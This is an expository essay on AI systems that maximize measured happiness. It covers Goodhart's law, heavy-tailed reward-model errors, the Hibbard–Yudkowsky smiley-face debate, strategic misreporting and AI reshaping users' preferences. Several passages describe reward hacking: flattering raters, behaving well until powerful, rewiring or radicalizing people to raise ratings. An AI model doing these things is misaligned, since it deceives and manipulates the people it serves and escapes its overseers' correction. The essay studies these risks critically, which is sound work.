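An AI that averages happiness can act only on the scores it receives, and each score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for happiness. A researcher who measures happiness with an imperfect proxy gets an imprecise estimate. An optimizer searches for the action that scores highest on that proxy, and an action can score highly either because it makes people happy or because the score overstates how happy it makes them.

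Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The best of a thousand policies

Suppose an AI has 1,000 policies to choose from. Each has a true benefit, which is how much it would add to average happiness, and a score, which is the true benefit plus an error. The benefits and errors are unrelated, and both follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

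The highest of 1,000 draws from such a bell curve is about 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out than the benefits, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the best-scoring policy scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The share of this that is real is

(variance of the benefits) / (variance of the benefits + variance of the errors)

Here half of the winning score is real, so the winning policy adds about 2.3. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 10.2, but the real share falls to 1/(1 + 9) and the policy adds only about 1.0. The worse instrument more than doubles the winning score while cutting the real gain by more than half.

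The instrument is unbiased because its errors average zero across all the policies. But the error for the policy that scores highest is positive on average, since a large positive error makes a policy more likely to win. The same problem arises at auctions when the firm that most overestimates the value of an oil field ends up buying it.

A well-designed AI could allow for this by shrinking each score towards zero. If all the errors have the same spread, the AI still picks the same policy but predicts a smaller benefit. Shrinking changes the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the true benefits of policies have a spread of 1 around zero. A score of 5 with an error spread of 1 then implies an expected benefit of 2.5, while a score of 10 with an error spread of 3 implies only 1, so the AI should choose the policy with the lower score. To do this, it needs estimates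 of how unreliable each score is, which designers will find hardest to provide for actions nobody has tried.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In this model, a longer search still helps because the true benefit of the winner keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed. You could easily meet someone a thousand times as rich as you, but you will never meet anyone ten times as tall.

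When the sum of two unrelated quantities is enormous and only one of them is heavy-tailed, that one is almost always the cause. So if the error in a score is heavy-tailed, an enormous score is nearly always the result of an enormous error. The table compares bell-curve errors with errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration.

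| Errors | Policies searched | Winning score | Winner's true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.03 |

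When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, searching a thousand times as many policies multiplies the highest score by ten but cuts the real benefit of the top-scoring policy by nine-tenths. As the search grows without limit, that benefit falls toward what the AI would get by picking a policy at random.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to earn high rewards. As a precaution, they also penalize the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues studied this penalty, which depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

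If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. A language model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with a huge, mistaken reward. Giving an answer with a reward of about 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average reward by about 10. So does giving an answer with a reward of about a million one time in 100,000. As the rewards get larger and the answers rarer, the penalty shrinks towards zero, and the model does people no more good than it did before training.

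The researchers tested two openly available reward models to see whether real errors have heavy tails. The rewards mostly followed an approximate bell curve. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high reward, but a language model that produced their best find 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03. These results are fairly reassuring, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

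Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are unrelated to the true benefits, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. They cite earlier experiments in which training too hard against a reward model made the answers worse. A variation on one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose an instrument measures very good and very bad policies perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on any policy whose benefit is between −1 and 1. Almost all the extreme scores then belong to mediocre policies, so the top-scoring policy almost never has a benefit above 1, however high its score.

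A survey scale from 0 to 10 rules out heavy-tailed errors, because no answer can be wrong by more than 10 points. But when several actions would bring everyone's score to 10, the AI's objective rates them equally, even if some make people happy and others only get people to answer 10.

### Measures that agree until the extremes

The errors in the selection model are random, but *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) describes a problem that remains even if researchers measure everything perfectly. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness are similar. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are.

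Alexander suggests that we don't notice these differences because we learn the word "happy" from easy cases. A child hears that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain isn't. Both examples fit life satisfaction and pleasant feelings equally well, so two children could learn different meanings of the word and still agree about nearly everyone they meet. They might discover the difference only when someone asks whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

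Alexander doubts that the comparison with grip strength goes far enough. If two measures have a correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 options on the first is about 3.2 standard deviations above average on that measure and about 2.6 above average on the second. If measures of happiness diverged only this much, choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But turning the universe into nervous tissue in a state of euphoria would be ideal on one view of what is good and an abomination on others. He compares moral views to train lines that share a track across the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

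The correlation exists because health, friends and money raise both measures in the lives people lead now. It may not hold for an experience machine or a drug that nobody has invented, which might raise one measure and sharply lower the other.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed giving machines "unconditional love for all humans", and people have argued since then about how a powerful AI might exploit a measure of happiness. Under this proposal, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

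In a slide for a talk, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, Hibbard specified that the machines shouldn't have a single value for average human happiness, because that would reward killing unhappy people. He wanted them to be like a mother who values every child.

In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard on a mailing list that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness could meet its objective by giving people a euphoria drug or by making vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he changed the mannequins to molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy, which became the standard example.

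In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one particular kind of neural network. He also thought Yudkowsky's example contradicted itself, because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than we do. He added that he had already improved his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it.

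Yudkowsky answered in the essay *Magical Categories*. Suppose trainers give the machine photos of smiles labeled positive and photos of frowns, cats and boats labeled negative. The rules "human smiles only" and "human smiles and molecular smiley faces" both fit these labels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and vastly more ways to divide them into two groups, so no realistic set of photos could eliminate every rule but one. We find it obvious that a molecular smiley face doesn't count because we know what we want the machine for, and that knowledge isn't in the photos.

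His second argument applies even if the machine recognizes exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can most easily get more smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful, it can fix a person's face in a permanent smile and make copies. Asking for people's agreement, as in the 2004 design, would give the machine a reason to mass-produce things that resemble people agreeing.

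In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) recalls that by 2008 he had changed his target and wanted machines to value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. That removes the incentive to manufacture smiles, but a machine would still need some way to measure satisfaction.

### Loosemore's criticism

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, agrees with Hibbard and extends the complaint to a family of stories, including one in which an AI told to maximize pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning can go wrong and that its programmers make mistakes. If the programmers protested that they never meant this, the machine would have excellent evidence of such a mistake. The story works only if the machine ignores them, as though its conclusions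 could never be wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's plans against its programmers' intentions. He warned that a machine maximizing the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with people before acting would rewire them before checking. His reply is good because a rule to ask first would block the plan, but a machine with such a rule is no longer just maximizing a happiness score.

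Loosemore's argument is weaker where it moves from a machine doubting its reasoning to a machine doubting its goal. The machine can learn from the protest that its programmers wanted something else, but this changes its plan only if its goal depends on what they wanted. Similarly, an accountant may use a tax loophole despite knowing that parliament never intended it.

### Understanding happiness and pursuing it

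Hibbard and Loosemore were mostly discussing whether a superintelligence would understand what happiness is. Yudkowsky's second argument is about whether its training would make happiness its goal. A machine could understand happiness and still end up with a different goal.

Hibbard looks largely right about what AI can understand. The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 can easily tell a happy person from a molecular smiley face and explain why paralysing someone's face in a smile wouldn't make them happy. Yudkowsky was right that a small set of labelled photos can't teach this, but developers no longer rely on one. They train models on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many descriptions of fake smiles, happy tears and unhappy rich people. The models still can't find a settled answer where people have none. They can set out the arguments about whether life in an experience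 machine is good, but philosophers disagree about this and the training data contain the same disagreement.

Yudkowsky's objection about goals still stands. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, and the reward comes from a rater or an automatic grader, neither of which observes how happy people end up. Even if a model can distinguish helping a person from pleasing a rater, it earns no extra reward for helping when pleasing scores just as well. Current assistants, for example, sometimes flatter users even though they can explain what is wrong with flattery.

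That doesn't show that a more powerful model would do anything like wiring people's faces into smiles. Today's models give people a lot of real help, and nobody has given one the powers in Yudkowsky's story. His prediction is also hard to test, because he expects the machine to behave well until it no longer has to.

Designers could have one AI judge how happy people are and train another to maximize its judgments. The judge would be far better than a smile detector, but its scores would still contain errors, and the second AI would be searching for actions that score highly. Even if the judge were right about every case people had thought of, it could still be wrong about the cases the second AI finds.

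### When answers steer resources

People, not just a superintelligence, can exploit a happiness score. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) accepts that surveys measure happiness well enough for research but argues that governments shouldn't maximize the resulting score.

Politicians care about the public's happiness, but also about their own advantage and their party's ideology. They can pursue those other aims when they are safe from defeat, and otherwise they pursue votes, which depend on more than happiness. The same problem could arise with an AI, because the people who control it might stand for election.

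An official target also gives governments a reason to improve the figure without improving anything else. Some have lowered their unemployment figures by no longer counting the long-term unemployed. Countries that wanted to join the euro had to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, and several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the limit. Happiness figures would be easier to manipulate, because there are so many measures to choose from and answers depend on the wording and order of the questions. A care home paid for having happy residents could also time its survey to follow the Christmas party.

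Respondents have reasons to distort the score. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a scheme that gives regions money according to how happy their residents say they are. Lying in a survey carries almost no penalty, and Stutzer knows of no way to measure wellbeing that makes honest answers the respondent's best choice.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that nobody can trust a national happiness index once it has become a policy goal. The examples from unemployment and budget figures don't support such a definite conclusion. In a regional survey of 1,000 people, someone who answers 2 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.005, so most people would gain little by lying and might well answer honestly out of habit. The incentive to lie would be much stronger if an AI asked everyone and acted on each person's answer.

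Frey and Stutzer have two other objections that would apply even if everyone told the truth. Maximizing happiness would give less compensation to accident victims who adapt well to their injuries, and happiness data can't be used to decide whether that is fair. Maximizing happiness would also leave citizens with nothing to do except report how they feel. Stutzer calls them "metric stations" and cites a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages chose their development projects by direct vote, and representatives chose for the others. The projects were similar, but villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with them. An AI that counted this satisfaction would have a reason to let people vote, but only where voting raised their scores.

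### Exaggeration and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

An AI that maximizes the average sends help where it expects the largest gains, so people benefit from exaggerating how much a decision matters to them. Ana, Ben and Chloe, who have to choose between the city and the country, gave the city a total of 18 and the country 12. Ben, who honestly rates them 4 and 6, can change the result by himself:

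| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Ben, exaggerating | 0 | 10 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 16 |

If Chloe exaggerates as well, the country wins 20 to 10. Everyone now uses only the two ends of the scale, so adding up the scores amounts to counting votes.

Range normalization, which gives everyone's answers the same range, stops this when there are only two options, but not when there are three. With the coast as a third choice, the rescaled totals were 2.33 for the city and 2 for the country. If Ben pretends that he would hate the city as much as the coast, his score for the city drops from 0.67 to 0, the city's total falls to 1.67, and the country wins.

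A cleverer formula can't remove the problem completely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently studied rules that don't use chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. They proved that under any such rule, either one person always gets their favourite of the options that can win, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by lying. Gibbard's version also covers rules that collect scores instead of rankings.

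The theorem doesn't show that such opportunities are common or that people would notice them. In a population of millions, one person's lie rarely changes anything. Organized groups could change much more, and so could a popular AI assistant that worked out which answer would benefit each of its users most.

Each condition in the theorem also suggests a way to avoid its result. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Limiting which preferences people may have can also help. Suppose three bears must share porridge at one temperature, and their favourites are 40, 55 and 70 degrees. Averaging their requests gives 55, but the third bear can raise that to 65 by asking for 100. Taking the middle request gives 55 whether the third bear asks for 70 or 100. The remaining option is to use chance in making the decision.

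### Rules that ignore intensity

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) develops methods like these for an AI that makes many decisions affecting many people. Each decision is between two options. The researchers assume that a person's preference is a weighted sum of the options' features. When deciding who gets a kidney, for example, one person might give more weight to a patient's age and another to how long the patient has waited.

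One method holds a separate vote on every decision. The AI learns which option each person prefers, but not how strongly. Extra votes for an option can never make the AI less likely to choose it, so nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. People also can't gain by conceding one decision to win another, because the votes are separate and people's gains from different decisions add up.

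Another method, random dictatorship, picks a person by lottery and decides as that person would. With a fair lottery, the three housemates have a one-in-three chance of moving to the city and a two-in-three chance of moving to the country. Housemates can only hurt themselves by lying, because their stated preferences matter only if they win. Instead of running a lottery each time, developers can usually train a single model whose answers vary in the same proportions.

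Ordinary preference training comes close to picking a random rater for each decision and copying that rater's choice. When developers pool people's ratings without recording who gave them, the trained model has the same effect on people, on average, as this random procedure would. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, the method gives them no reason to lie.

These methods resist exaggeration by ignoring how much each person would gain or lose, but maximising average happiness requires that information. Suppose 99 people would each gain 0.05 points from a loud street party, and one neighbour with a migraine would lose 8. The party would lower total happiness by about 3 points, but it would win a vote 99 to 1 and go ahead 99% of the time under a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do in such cases, compared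 with the choices that would produce the most total benefit.

The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices studied: kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and answers from language models. None of them had a small group that cared intensely about something nearly everyone else mildly opposed. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on what mattered and differed in how much. But both random dictatorship and the policy with the highest total benefit would have left some of the 2,387 people who rated language models' answers worse off than if the AI had chosen at random.

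These results depend on the assumption about weighted sums. The methods also protect only against people who misstate what they want. They don't stop a company or an AI from changing what people want, and somebody still has to decide who gets a vote.

An AI could learn something about intensity from surveys in which respondents have nothing to gain. It could use anonymous answers to estimate how much migraines lower happiness on average, and then give every migraine patient the same priority. Nobody could get more help by exaggerating their answer, but someone with unusually severe migraines would get no more help than other migraine patients. People might also exaggerate their symptoms to get the diagnosis. Stutzer recommends using wellbeing surveys as one source of information among several, partly so that people keep answering them honestly.

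## Making people easier to satisfy

An AI with a perfectly accurate happiness score could raise it by changing people instead of their circumstances, and changing people may cost much less. Suppose a paid carer for Dev's father would raise Dev's experienced happiness from 3 to 6 for £30,000 a year, while a daily pill would do the same for £300. With £30,000, the AI could hire one carer and add 3 points, or give the pill to a hundred people like Dev and add 300. All hundred would really feel better, so the higher score would be accurate.

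Something similar holds if the score measures life satisfaction or fulfilled desires. People tend to be satisfied when what they have matches what they want, so the AI can either give them more or get them to want less.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

A hedonist could welcome a pill or an implant that made people feel good whatever happened to them. It might also raise life satisfaction, if cheerful people judge their lives more kindly. It would do little for someone whose wellbeing depends on getting what they want or on goods such as friendship, because it wouldn't change their circumstances, and Dev's father, for example, would still need looking after.

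Early experiments suggested that making people easier to satisfy would be simple. The American psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons that stimulated their brains through implanted electrodes. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes one of them, a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19, who pressed his button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Rats had already behaved similarly, pressing levers to stimulate their own brains. According to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, James Olds originally concluded that they did so because it was pleasurable.

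### Wanting and liking

Later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward, which is the urge to get it, from liking it, which is the pleasure of having it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which one changed without the other. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. After researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains, the rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

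People show the same split between wanting and liking. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes. In another study, cocaine users could press a button for a very low dose of cocaine or one for salt water. They insisted both were worthless, yet kept choosing the cocaine. Robinson and Berridge think addiction works this way in vulnerable people, whose wanting grows with repeated use while their liking stays the same or declines.

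Patient B-19's 1,500 presses therefore show that he wanted the stimulation, but not how much he enjoyed it. Heath reported that it gave him pleasure and warmth, so he probably enjoyed it somewhat. But an AI that inferred happiness from people's choices would count every press as a success, and might fill the world with people who craved something they barely liked.

Researchers dispute whether this account of addiction covers heroin. Critics cite brain scans of dependent users who felt euphoric on heroin but showed no measurable rise in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these scans detect only large rises and that the users had taken methadone a day earlier. Whoever is right, euphoria without a detectable rise in dopamine fits the claim that pleasure depends on something other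 than dopamine.

To maximize pleasure itself, an AI would have to increase how much people like things, not just how much they want them. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) traces liking to a small set of "hedonic hotspots" and wanting to a much larger system. Reaching the hotspots may be harder than producing cravings, but it isn't hopeless, since a drug that doesn't act on dopamine made dopamine-depleted rats like sweetness more.

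Doctors already use implanted electrodes to treat severe depression, with mixed results. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, cite an analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders, though no regulator has approved the treatment. Two large trials stopped early because stimulation did not significantly outperform the control condition, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. Even when the treatment works, it relieves an illness, which doesn't show that stimulation could keep a healthy person delighted for decades. If it could, someone would have to set the level, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* asks whether that should be the doctor or the patient. An AI maximizing experienced happiness would choose whatever level gave the highest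 score, regardless of what either of them wanted.

### Expectations, temperament and taught desires

Lowering people's expectations would mainly raise life satisfaction. In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues found that people playing a gambling game were happiest when they did better than they had expected, not simply when they won more. But expecting a good result also made them happier while they waited, so pessimism had a downside. An AI that controlled what people saw could influence what they expected. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less and reported higher wellbeing. The study shows that a change in media can raise reported wellbeing, although lower expectations may not have been the reason.

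An AI could also influence which people are born. Cheerful people score well on both experienced happiness and life satisfaction, and twin studies usually attribute around a third of the differences in wellbeing to genes. Suppose a genetic test could predict 1% of the differences in life satisfaction, which have a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 0.22 points on average, but over 80 years that comes to about 17 WELLBYs, worth over £200,000 at the Treasury's price. This would not make any individual happier, because it would change which child is born.

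Teaching people to want things that are easy to provide would satisfy the simple version of desire theory. A person who wants only a walk and a bowl of soup can have every desire fulfilled. Some evidence suggests that wants can shift in this way, since people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that recommendation systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, so today's systems change habits more easily than they produce contentment.

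### Muehlhauser and Helm's genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask what would happen if someone took these methods as far as possible. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after a creature in Jewish folklore that sometimes does exactly as it is told, with unintended results. The genie has almost unlimited power and follows precise instructions without common sense. You have fifty years to give it a moral theory, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever.

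If you tell an AI to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If only human pleasure counts, it might alter our brains so that lying motionless on the ground feels as good as anything can.

Telling an AI to fulfil people's desires doesn't help much, because those desires conflict. Two people who want to win the same race can't both be satisfied, but two people who want to lie on the ground can. Rewiring everyone to want to lie on the ground would be easier than building a utopia for people as they are now.

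The argument depends on the genie having no other constraints. Muehlhauser and Helm consider adding rules, such as a ban on harming humans. If the rule is separate from the machine's goals, they expect the machine to find a way around it. If the rule is one of the goals, they object that words such as "harm" are too ambiguous.

Their objection to separate rules is a good one if the machine is otherwise a pure maximizer. The objection about ambiguity is weaker, because vague words still have clear cases. People disagree about whether a rude remark is harmful, but hardly anyone would doubt that paralysing the whole population is. A powerful optimizer might still find a harmful action that the rule doesn't cover, so the rule would have to block much more than the obvious disasters.

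Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they can't show that every moral theory would go wrong. They also treat our disgust at these worlds as evidence that we value more than pleasure, which a hedonist can deny. They do show that fulfilling desires does not protect people from having those desires changed.

### Adaptive preferences

People can also lower their expectations without help from a machine. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously giving up on what they can't have. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options produced those wants. Once the fox has decided the grapes are sour, fencing off the vineyard takes away nothing it wants.

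Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. A beggar or an oppressed housewife may learn to enjoy small comforts and stop hoping for more, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. One of Sen's examples is a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, though Sen argued that widows were generally more deprived. Respondents were describing their health, not their happiness, but their answers show how badly self-reports can miss deprivation.

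Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. She proposed judging people's lives by what they can do and be, including whether they can be healthy, as well as by how satisfied they are.

Suppose an AI is maximizing life satisfaction, and a girl who has never considered going to school rates hers at 7. If the AI offers her a place, her score may barely change, so the AI would have little reason to offer it. If it tells her what other girls learn but can't find her a place, her score may fall to 5, so the AI would have a reason not to tell her.

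However, people don't adapt completely. Poorer and unemployed people still report lower scores, so the scores reflect a lot of deprivation. A hedonist can also distinguish a woman who says she is content while in pain from one who really feels fine. Better measurement would help the woman in pain, but the dispute about the woman who feels fine is whether she is missing anything that matters.

Not every adjusted preference is suspect. Someone who, at 35, gives up on becoming a professional footballer and takes up coaching has adapted sensibly. Elster accepted deliberate changes of this kind, such as a Stoic training himself to want less, but objected to changes that happen without the person's awareness.

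### When an AI alters the preferences that judge it

An AI that learns from people's ratings can influence the people who rate it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. The model consists of the world's possible states, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each step. Normally the rule for giving rewards never changes.

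Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their ratings. If the world is in state s and the AI takes action a, the probability of each new state s′ and new cognitive state θ′ is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can earn different rewards depending on which version of the person rates it. To choose a plan, designers have to decide which version's ratings count.

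Suppose an AI plans Dev's free evenings for two years. It can help him write a novel, show him television dramas or give him a repetitive phone game. A year of the dramas or the game changes his tastes, but a year of writing doesn't, and he enjoys the novel as much in the second year as in the first. He rates each year from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Dev's rating now | His rating after a year of it | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by later preferences |
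|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Television | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Phone game | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 20 |

If the AI scores both years by Dev's initial preferences, it helps with the novel. If it scores each year by his preferences at the time, it chooses television, which has the highest total (5 + 9 = 14). If it scores both years by his later preferences, it gives him the phone game, which he now thinks would be a terrible way to spend his evenings.

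Planning further ahead makes the game more attractive. Over six years, it scores 1 + (5 × 10) = 51 points under current preferences, compared with 50 for television and 36 for the novel. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting with one permanent change in a person's preferences. An AI that maximizes ratings as they come in, and plans far enough ahead, will make the change if it leads to a higher long-run average rating than any plan without it.

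Their own example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. Once converted, he gives 100 points to seeing them and −100 to being left alone. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the ratings and probabilities can give both answers, because those numbers are the same in the two cases.

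### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI in this position. One of their test cases comes from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because later gains outweigh his early objection |
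| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all, so the AI has even more reason to manipulate |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may stop people changing their minds, and it makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't aim for better preferences than those, and Derek still becomes a poet |
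| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not affect how their preferences develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later effects | The AI serves clickbait that people soon regret, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | The version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the version, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
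| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, with a veto for each | The AI leaves both Bob and Diana alone |

The last and most cautious of these lets the AI act only if no possible version of the person would rate the result worse than doing nothing. The AI can still influence people within that limit. The rule protects Bob, but it also denies Diana her exercise.

These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows how people's preferences change, so better knowledge wouldn't remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

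### The case for changing people

An anaesthetic changes the patient rather than the operation, and nobody objects to it for that reason. People usually go to therapy for depression because it changes how they feel and often what they want. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. An AI that refused to influence anyone would leave upbringing and advertising to shape what people want, and neither is obviously a better influence than the AI.

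A hedonist can accept much of what critics find disturbing. If lying on the ground really felt better than any other life, without boredom or regret, we may be disgusted only because we can't imagine it properly. Hedonists have practical reasons to keep some bad feelings, because pain warns people of injuries and anger leads them to fight injustice. But those reasons would weaken if a powerful AI prevented the injuries and injustices. The remaining disagreement, as with the experience machine, is whether living in reality matters apart from how life feels. In that case, most people gave reality some weight.

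Education is a more difficult case for defenders of the average-happiness objective because it often makes people want things that are hard to get, such as interesting work or a fairer government. An AI that maximized satisfaction would have a reason to provide calming therapy and to cut any lessons that left people dissatisfied.

### Which changes are acceptable

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, making this the most commonly disliked feature. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias.

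One approach is to ask how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from thinking a case through, and might treat other changes as noise. After a legitimate change, the AI could give more weight to later answers. But it would need to know why someone changed their mind, and it can't tell that from two conflicting answers.

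Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on an AI that tries to improve people's wellbeing:

- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between people's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- People should still endorse what happened when they look back.
- It should change preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline such as the influence of a human tutor.
- It shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
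- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

In the case of Dev's phone game, much depends on the limit on the size and speed of preference changes. Dev endorses the game afterwards because the AI has changed the preferences he judges it by. He needn't believe anything false, and if the game has replaced his other ambitions, he feels no conflict. Keeping his options open helps only if the AI is unsure what he wants. The limit could block the plan, but designers have to choose how much change to allow and how quickly, and a strict limit might also stop an AI from helping someone overcome an addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

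Muehlhauser and Helm favour asking what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. A woman who craves cake but wishes she didn't could then welcome help losing the craving. This approach gives a sensible answer for her and probably for Diana, but the AI would again have to guess which desires people wish they had.

Consent in advance is easier to check, and it separates most therapy from the phone game. But small children can't give it, and their parents and teachers have to shape them somehow. Adults may consent because they have no good alternative. Heath was trying to rid patient B-19 of his attraction to men as well as his depression. A man in a society that punished such relationships might well have asked for that treatment, and his life might have become easier if it had worked. Elster's and Nussbaum's concerns apply here, because his request would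 have depended on the options other people had taken away. An AI maximizing his happiness could change him or change everyone else, and it would almost always find changing him easier.

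## What training on people's approval already shows

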